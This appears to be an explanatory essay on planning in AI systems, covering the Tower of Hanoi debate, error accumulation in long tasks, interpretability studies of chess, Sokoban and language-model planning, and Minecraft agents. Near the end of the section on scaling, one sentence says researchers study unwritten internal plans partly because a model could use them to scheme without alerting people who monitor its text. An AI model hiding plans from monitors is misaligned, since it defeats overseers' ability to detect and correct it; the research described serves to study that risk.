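The experiment shows that good results with random strings don't guarantee that a model will follow the stated rules when they conflict with familiar meanings. A planning program never makes this kind of mistake. But misleading names would slow people down too, and few real tasks have labels optimised to confuse the reader. Both models also date from 2025 and are weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nobody tested this way.

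### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is a model of task decomposition. To move *n* disks, first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

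T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The same method works for any number of disks, so adding disks makes the solution longer without requiring a new idea.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested models that reason at length on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The team concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

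The study received wide press coverage and some sharp replies. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Lawsen credits largely to the model Claude Opus, made two main objections.

Lawsen argued that the test did not separate solving the puzzle from typing out the answer. Each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

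Output limits can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen notes that the models collapsed well before they ran out of room, and suggests that they stopped early to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues report in their revised version that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Stopping early wouldn't cause an illegal move near the beginning of the list. The program is better evidence that the models had learned the method, but it is a standard textbook exercise, so it doesn't show that they could have discovered the decomposition.

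Lawsen's other objection, that the study had counted models' answers to unsolvable puzzles as failures, was plainly right. One of Apple's puzzles requires pairs, each made up of an actor and an agent, to cross a river in a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs cannot all cross. The revised version drops these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their conclusion stands, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

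Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still struggled once there were about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and began to fail at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

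In the river puzzle, however, the model reliably took 100 pairs across when the boat held four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, so the 197 crossings needed for 100 pairs repeat a single pattern. This doesn't work with a boat for three, so the solver has to search for a less obvious sequence. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much planning it requires.

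### How far can a model follow a plan it already has?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that failures on long, simple tasks are failures of execution. The models in Apple's study started the Tower of Hanoi correctly, so they had the right plan but then made mistakes carrying it out. Apple's finding that giving models the algorithm didn't help fits this reading well, because instructions are of little use to a solver that has trouble following them.

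To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common words, each with a number. The experimenter then gives the model words in a chosen order, and the model only has to look up each number and add it to a running total. For example, if the experimenter gives "apple" (17), "river" (−42) and "chair" (60), the model should answer 17, then −25, then 35.

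Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th step without a mistake.

A little arithmetic explains why small errors matter so much. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing *n* steps is pⁿ. To find the length at which success falls to half, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

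n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, this gives 69 steps. At 99.9% it gives 693, and at 99.99% about 6,930. Each improvement is less than one percentage point and would barely show on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the number of steps by ten. This may be one reason the measured length of software tasks that models can complete has grown so quickly.

A solver's performance can appear to collapse as a puzzle gets longer, even if its understanding of the puzzle and its error rate per move stay the same. A solver that gets 99% of Tower of Hanoi moves right would finish the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight, and about three times in 100,000 with ten.

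A constant, independent error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 before its first mistake, but with 12 it made one before move 50. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when the team removed the randomness from its choice of words, so random sampling alone doesn't explain its mistakes. In the running-total task, earlier errors also made later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation record to include wrong totals, the models made more mistakes on later steps, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reasoned before each answer were largely free of it.

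Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. By the formula, 2,100 steps correspond to an accuracy of about 99.97% per step.

### What error correction changes

The formula assumes that a model never repairs a mistake. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right on the first try and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Only one step in 1,000 then goes wrong for good, so the model has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69, even though it is no better at getting each step right the first time. The length it can manage then depends mainly on how many errors go unnoticed or can't be undone. A wrong but legal move in the Tower of Hanoi adds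 a few moves to the solution, whereas a bad push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable.

A person can also build error correction into the software around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated each request several times in separate calls. In one version, it used the first answer that came up three times.

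Voting works very well when errors are rare and independent. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, a solver that takes one answer per move has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without a mistake. If a move needs three votes to win, a wrong move wins about once in 100 million decisions, even if all the wrong answers agree. The chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is then about 1%. Real errors aren't fully independent, and a few of MAKER's moves took many more votes than the rest, so MAKER also discarded answers that showed warning signs of an error.

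MAKER is strong evidence that errors don't inevitably make long chains of model calls fail. But its designers had divided the puzzle into single moves in advance, which is unusually easy for the Tower of Hanoi. A solver can move the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Anyone who knows this rule can solve the puzzle without planning. Most long tasks have no known rule of this kind, and voting can't produce one.

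## What researchers find inside the networks

A solver can complete the Tower of Hanoi by following a plan or by applying a rule that gives one move at a time, and both methods can produce the same moves. To find out how a network chose its moves, researchers study its activations, the numbers it calculates while turning an input into an output.

Planning can involve at least three abilities, and each needs its own evidence. A network may represent a future step, meaning that its activations contain information about an action it hasn't taken yet. It may search by generating several possible plans and choosing one. It may also form new subgoals, dividing a task in a way that nobody built into its rewards or training data.

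### Reading activations and changing them

Kobayashi and colleagues used the two main methods, probing and intervention. Researchers train a probe to read information, such as the move the network will make ten steps later, from the network's activations. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the answer by itself. As a check, researchers train a second probe on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network. If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's success is not evidence of what the network learned.

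A probe can succeed even when no planning takes place. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. A probe may also detect information that the network never uses.

Researchers can test whether a network's activations help cause its actions by changing the activations and observing what the network does. They can set some activations to zero, copy in activations from a different input, or push them towards values that a probe associates with another plan. If the network's later actions change to match the new plan, the activations were helping to cause those actions. This is stronger evidence than a probe's correct prediction, but it needs controls because any large change to the activations can disrupt the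 network.

### Chess: the next move but one

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, without the engine's tree search. The network picks a move after one pass through 15 layers and still plays strongly, with a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who sees the checkmate in advance has a reason to give up the knight. The team wanted to know whether Leela also represents the rook move before it plays the knight move.

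Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team could test each square's effect separately. They changed one detail of a position, such as a single piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the largest effect in each puzzle was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

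The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. They set one of that head's attention weights to zero, leaving the network's other 1.5 million or so unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability Leela gave the correct move. A probe could predict the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

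These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line, so they did not test whether the network compares different lines. They also used only puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead and that Leela solved correctly. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves. How far ahead Leela looked depended heavily on the position.

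A network can look ahead and still choose a bad move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network appears to solve partway through its layers but then gets wrong. It argues that the network still looks ahead in these puzzles, but that learned preferences override the look-ahead.

This version of Leela learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run. Its training data therefore came from a program that people had built to look ahead, although nobody gave it a plan for any of the puzzles.

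### Sokoban: a network without a planning module

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next, on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The network had three layers, each a grid matching the board, and ran through them three times before every move.

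The network had no tree search and no built-in model of how the game works, but it still solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When Guez and colleagues made it wait for a few steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty ones. A simple reflex shouldn't improve with more time on an unchanged board, so they argued that the network had learned something like planning. They defined planning by behaviour, as the ability to cope with new layouts, learn from limited data and use extra computation time.

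People supplied some of the subgoals through the reward. The network received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off, and a small penalty for each step. The reward didn't set the order in which to place the boxes. In some levels, putting the nearest box on a target blocks the others, so the network had to learn when to pass up an early reward.

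### The plan in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar network and looked for its plans. For every square on the board, they used a probe to predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes did much better than probes given only the board.

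The team then tried to change the plans. They made levels with a short route and a long one, and used the probes to alter the activations to represent the long route. If the activations were a plan, the network should then take the long route. When the team altered the player's route, the network did so in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. For changes to a box's route, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

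Those levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted box movements with over 90% accuracy even 50 steps in advance. They trained other probes too, and measured how often changing the information each probe had found changed the network's action to match. The prediction score in this table runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases:

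| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Interventions that changed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's movement | 86 | 49% |
| Direction of the player's movement | 72 | 7% |
| Which box the player will push next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target will receive a box next | 54 | 5% |

The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but changing the information it detected hardly ever affected the network's behaviour. Researchers using only probes could easily have mistaken this information for part of the plan.

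The network seemed to resist bad changes. It often did not move a box in a direction that would get the box stuck. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted any that worked without an obvious jam, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%. In most cases, when the team stopped steering the network towards a worse plan, it formed a better one and followed it.

### How a plan forms over successive passes

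Probes showed that a plan was there, but gave only a rough idea of how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the process from the network's weights. They found that the network stores its plan in "path channels", grids of activations that each stand for one direction. For example, a high value on a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

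The plan grows as the network runs through its layers again and again:

1. The network marks a few squares around the boxes and targets with likely directions.
2. On each pass, it extends these marks by a few squares, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two ends meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These stop a path from growing through them, and they can also spread back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it.
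4. If a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When a box can reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right, both routes are active in the network at first. In one such level, the network settled on the slightly stronger route within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active, which shows that the network uses those connections to choose between them.

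The network can also keep its own steps in order, on a small scale, by storing part of a plan until it is needed. When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, one set of channels holds the second box's direction well in advance and passes it to another set once the first box has gone through.

To test how much the network relies on path channels, the team erased the information these channels had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing the same number of each still left a larger drop for path channels, at 41.3%. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately.

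Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. It found no sign that the network assigns each plan a value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. The 2025 study found alternative routes competing, but the network doesn't compare their lengths. It usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The network therefore chooses among alternatives, but more crudely than AlphaZero's tree search does.

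### Thinking time and where planning fails

If plans form over several passes, extra passes should improve them. Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes, and found that its plan matched its later actions more closely as the passes went on. The plans also became readable at about the same point in training that the network began to benefit from waiting.

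Taufeeque and colleagues found that six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 lowered it slightly. Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding early mistakes. In levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't wait.

The network had also learned to give itself more time to plan. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Some of the rest may have been accidental, but most seem to serve the same purpose as waiting.

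The network failed on very long paths. After the team changed the network's output stage to work on larger boards, it solved every simple zigzag level up to 15 × 15 squares but no larger ones, however much extra time it was given. The 2025 study helps explain why. When the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 × 40 level. It had apparently learned a method that works at larger sizes, but with connections too weak to keep a long path stable.

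### Language models: Dallas, Austin and a rabbit

Language models are harder to study because their activations don't match the squares of a board. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a second network trained to imitate parts of it. This second network breaks the model's activity into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers use it to form a theory about how the features affect one another, then test the theory by changing the original model.

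In one test, researchers had the model complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It produced "Austin", which it could have memorised. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

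The rhyme experiment is closer to planning. Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the model became more likely to end the line with "green". The same change at other positions had no effect. Hanna and Ameisen note that such changes also altered the words leading up to the rhyme, so the model was writing towards the planned word.

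This plan covers one line of seven words, and the method often fails to find a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some features. They say the tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. Their experiments show that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it plans or how far ahead.

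### Does planning grow with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They used a stricter standard than most earlier work, counting an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word or idea and to choose earlier words that fit. For example, when a model reads "The capital of Texas", its activations may already represent Austin. But the next word, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was, so there is no sign that the representation of Austin caused the model to choose it.

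Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", the model must first write "an". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Turning these features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and making them five times as strong greatly improved its choices where it had failed. Strengthening them helped even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, which seem to have an early form of the same mechanism.

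A plan that reaches one word past the next is very short, and the results for rhyming couplets were less encouraging. The larger models completed more than half of 985 couplets with a correct rhyme and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom seemed to choose the earlier words to lead up to it. When the researchers activated a target word while a model was writing prose, some planning appeared, and it increased with model size. The models' ability to reach a target word improved before their ability to prepare for it.

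Other work from 2026 also has mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in all three model families it covers, probes detect more information about the coming rhyme at the line break in larger models. But when researchers intervened on the models, they found a place where this information affects the rhyme in only some model sizes and designs. Larger models therefore seem to contain more information about what they will write, without always using it at the point where a probe can detect it.

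These results suggest that internal planning increases modestly with scale, at least in small tasks. They don't show how far ahead today's largest models plan, because the Qwen-3 circuits come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen study plans that a model doesn't write out, partly because a model could use such plans to scheme without alerting people who monitor its text.

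### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals, whatever its design, must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that this model can be recovered from its behaviour.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action. The agent must also accept different goals and do nearly as well as possible on a large set of them, including goals with several steps. Under these conditions, someone who knows the agent's goal and sees how it acts can estimate the probability of each result of each action. The estimates become more accurate as the agent gets closer to the best possible performance and as the goals have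 more steps.

An agent's choices can reveal its predictions. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an agent must choose between two goals for ten pushes, making the door open more than *k* times or making it open at most *k* times. A good agent chooses the more likely goal. When *k* is six, "more than six" has a 65% chance, and when *k* is seven, "at most seven" has a 62% chance. The agent should therefore switch from the first goal to the second when *k* reaches seven, which reveals that it treats the door as opening about 70% of the time. Offering more pushes would give a more precise figure.

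This result weakens the idea that an agent could become very general without learning a model of how its world works. But its conditions are hard to meet, since a NetHack player can't see most of the dungeon and few systems perform close to optimally on a wide range of long goals. The Sokoban network seems to have learned part of such a model, because the connections that extend its paths encode where each push will move a box. The theorem doesn't explain that finding, because the network has only one type of goal.

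The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The information could be spread through a huge set of learned responses, with no mechanism for simulating possible futures and comparing them. The theorem doesn't require any hierarchy either. The model it guarantees predicts the results of single actions, so an agent could satisfy the theorem without treating "get to the airport" as a unit.

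There is also little evidence that networks form their own subgoals. The Sokoban network plans box movements square by square, and its designers had rewarded it for placing each box. A planned rhyme is more like a subgoal, because it is a target that shapes the words before it, but the model had read many poems with end rhymes. Kobayashi and colleagues' network represented subgoals, but it had learned them from experts who were already pursuing them. A stronger test would use a task in which neither the rewards nor the training examples mark the useful intermediate states. Researchers would then have to find such a state represented in the activations before the network reached it, and show that replacing that representation changed the whole sequence of actions that followed.

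## Minecraft: from the first diamond to the Ender Dragon

In Minecraft, a player explores a large, randomly generated world of blocks, gathering materials and turning them into tools. Researchers use it to test systems on long tasks because many of its steps depend on earlier ones. Most have aimed for a diamond, and a few for the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Their systems got the order of the steps from different sources, including rewards, recordings of people playing, a list of subtasks, and general knowledge of the game.

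### Two routes through the game

A new player starts with bare hands. The usual route to a diamond is:

1. Break a tree into logs and make planks and sticks from them.
2. Build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe and make a stone pickaxe.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, build a furnace from eight cobblestones, and smelt the ore into ingots.
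5. Make an iron pickaxe from three ingots and two sticks.
6. Find a diamond deep underground and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

The game enforces most of this order. For example, a player who mines iron ore with a wooden pickaxe destroys the ore and gets nothing.

The route to the dragon is longer and passes through three dimensions. The player builds an obsidian portal, lights it with flint and steel, and enters the Nether, an underworld of lava and monsters. Fortresses there contain monsters called blazes, which drop rods that the player grinds into powder. Tall creatures called Endermen drop pearls. The player combines the powder and pearls into Eyes of Ender, which show the way to an underground stronghold and open a portal there to the End, where the dragon lives. Ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon during the fight.

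Players can collect the blaze rods and ender pearls in either order. The route doesn't strictly require a diamond, because a player can make the Nether portal's obsidian in place from lava and water. A planner therefore has some choices to make, especially if several players share the work.

### VPT: human videos, then rewards

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reported the first computer agent to craft diamond tools, which can take a proficient person more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The team at OpenAI first trained a network on a small set of recordings that included the players' key presses and mouse movements, so that it could infer a player's action between one frame and the next. They used this network to label a huge collection of online videos with the players' actions, then trained another network to imitate those players.

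VPT was then trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining items on the path to a diamond pickaxe. People therefore supplied the order of the steps through both the videos and the rewards.

This practice failed when it started from the general imitation model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back on the project, gives the researchers' explanation that the model failed to craft items, so it couldn't learn even the steps that lead to a pickaxe. Practice worked when it started from a version trained on the first few minutes of human games, when players consistently build crafting tables and simple tools.

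Crafting was rare before the reinforcement learning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, later ran both imitation models in hour-long games. The general model built a crafting table in 1.7% of them and the early-game model in 4.7%. Neither made a wooden pickaxe. A reward can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, so the choice of which part of the human games to copy mattered a great deal. That choice worked as a curriculum, although the team that made it never wrote down a list of steps.

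### DreamerV3: no human games, but twelve rewards

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch without human data or curricula". Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms they tested found one. They used the same settings for more than 150 other tasks, so they hadn't tuned the algorithm to Minecraft.

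According to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025), Dreamer did earn one point for each of 12 steps towards a diamond, such as making planks, building a furnace and forging an iron pickaxe. In the article, Danijar Hafner says that Dreamer improves "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do". That is fair for the actions, because nobody showed the agent how to break a tree or find iron. But Minecraft has hundreds of items, and the rewards identified the few that mattered. The game's rules then determined the order in which the agent had to get them, much as Dota's rules set the order of the rewards for destroying buildings.

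An agent of this kind depends on such rewards because it discounts distant ones. DreamerV3 used a discount factor of γ = 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value. A reward 24,000 steps away keeps about 5 × 10⁻³² of it, which is effectively nothing. If the diamond had been the only reward, an agent holding its first log would have had no measurable reason to make planks, even if it had learned that planks lead to diamonds. With the milestones, the next reward was usually close enough to affect the current choice.

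When DreamerV3 plays Minecraft, it takes the action its trained policy suggests, without looking ahead. It trains that policy on imagined play generated by its world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Each imagined sequence lasts 16 steps, less than a second at Minecraft's normal 20 steps a second, and another network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond that point. The agent's long sequences of actions in the game therefore come from learned habits and estimates of value, both of which were shaped by the milestones.

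DreamerV3 could also craft an item with a single ready-made command, whereas VPT had to open the crafting menu and move items with the mouse. This help removed some of the hardest fine control from the task, but the agent still had to choose what to craft.

### Voyager: a language model sets its own tasks

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 unchanged and trained no other model. It connected GPT-4 to the game through Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets programs control a Minecraft character. GPT-4 couldn't see the screen, but it received a text description of the character's health, belongings and surroundings, and it acted by writing short programs.

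The software around the model ran a fixed cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task. Its prompt says that the ultimate goal is to discover as many different things as possible, and that the next task shouldn't be too hard.
2. The software finds the five most relevant programs in a library of skills and gives them to GPT-4 along with basic commands.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, and the character runs it.
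4. A separate copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it didn't, the model gets the error messages and a critique, and revises the program.
5. A program that works goes into the library. After four failed rounds, the system moves on to another task.

The skills in the library resemble options, since each one packs a long run of actions into a single command. They also address a limitation of many robots, which could start a skill only from a familiar position. Voyager's program for making a stone shovel first checks whether the character has enough cobblestone and sticks, and collects or makes any that are missing, so the skill works from many more starting states.

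People designed this cycle, but GPT-4 chose the order of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choices with a random curriculum, Voyager discovered 93% fewer kinds of items. A human-written curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, probably because it couldn't adapt to the character's situation. For example, a player who starts in a desert may do better to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.

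The library mattered less than its fame suggests. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three attempts with the library and in none of three without it, a difference too small to mean much. Without the library, it also tended to stall late in a run. The team then emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library did save time, reducing the average number of rounds per task from between 26 and 36 to between 18 and 21.

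Checking seems to have been more important. Removing the copy of GPT-4 that judged success cut the number of items by 73%. AutoGPT, a popular agent program that the team adapted for comparison, also had GPT-4 divide each of the four unfamiliar tasks into subgoals, but it failed all 12 attempts. It lacked Voyager's skill library and self-verification. Since Voyager hardly needed the library to succeed, its ability to check whether it had reached a subgoal probably explains most of the gap.

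GPT-4's training data included information about Minecraft, and the team openly relied on this. The model still made mistakes about the game, sometimes suggesting making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, or burning cobblestone as fuel.

### Dreamer 4: a list of 25 subtasks

Dreamer 4 returned to mouse and keyboard control in 2025. It learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that simulation, so it never played the real game before its test. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games.

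Dreamer 4 had to choose more than 20,000 actions, according to the paper's summary, but people had divided the task into subtasks and set their order. During the test, the agent received 25 prompts in a fixed sequence, starting with ten logs and twenty planks and ending with "mine diamond". The sequence also specified when to build another crafting table.

The same study includes a useful measure of how much this helped. Before practising in the simulation, the agent learned by imitation, and the team trained one version that responded to subtask prompts and another that didn't. This table shows the percentage of games in which each version obtained an item:

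| Item | Imitation, no prompts | Imitation, with prompts | Full Dreamer 4, with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The prompts barely changed how often the agent made a wooden pickaxe, but they made it far more likely to make an iron one. An agent without prompts can copy the opening of a human game, but its mistakes and delays add up, and it soon reaches situations where the recordings don't make the next step obvious. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of giving the agent the order of subtasks, because the prompted version also learned what each subtask meant during training. Nobody reported how the full Dreamer 4 would do without the list of subtasks.

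The list omitted some steps. For example, it went from making a furnace to making iron ingots, without the steps of placing the furnace and adding fuel. Dreamer 4 had learned these intermediate steps from the recordings.

### Four agents and a one-paragraph goal

In the *Scientific American* article from April 2025, Jeff Clune, a member of the VPT team, named killing the Ender Dragon as an even bigger target for AI. Google DeepMind reported doing it in October 2026. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes an experiment with four copies of a general-purpose coding agent in a randomly generated world. A one-paragraph objective told the agents to defeat the dragon by any method within the rules of survival mode and said that "the players decide how to share the work".

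The agents used Mineflayer, as Voyager had, with an add-on that finds walking routes. They received no task list, skill library or advice about the game. Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it, read the text it returned, and then wrote the next one. A program might make the agent walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore nearby, and the median program ran for about half a minute. The agents talked through the game's chat and kept notes in a shared memory.

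They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. These are the times at which the team first reached each step:

| Step | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0 h 14 min |
| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min |
| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min |
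| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min |
| Stronghold portal lit | 13 h 17 min |
| The End | 13 h 33 min |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min |

Ten minutes in, one agent on the team proposed roles in the chat, and within a minute another answered with a different plan. They settled on having one agent look for food, beds and flint, one dig for diamonds, one smelt iron and make tools, and one prepare the portal. To divide the work this way, they had to recognise which steps could happen at the same time, and a single list of steps doesn't show that.

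Much of the later delay came from accidents. The team had blaze rods after about four hours but took more than six hours to bring the blaze powder home. One agent burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it, and a flying monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, one agent posted a rule to prevent further losses, and two minutes later another agent posted the cause and a fix.

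The team could continue after 605 deaths because a dead Minecraft player drops everything but returns to the world, where the portal, chests and shelters still stand. In NetHack, the first death would have ended the game. The run therefore shows very good recovery from errors more than a low error rate, and 22% of the programs ended in an error.

### Finding the stronghold

When a player throws an Eye of Ender, it flies towards the nearest stronghold. One throw shows the stronghold's direction but not its distance. An agent called janesick threw two from different places and calculated where the two lines of flight crossed.

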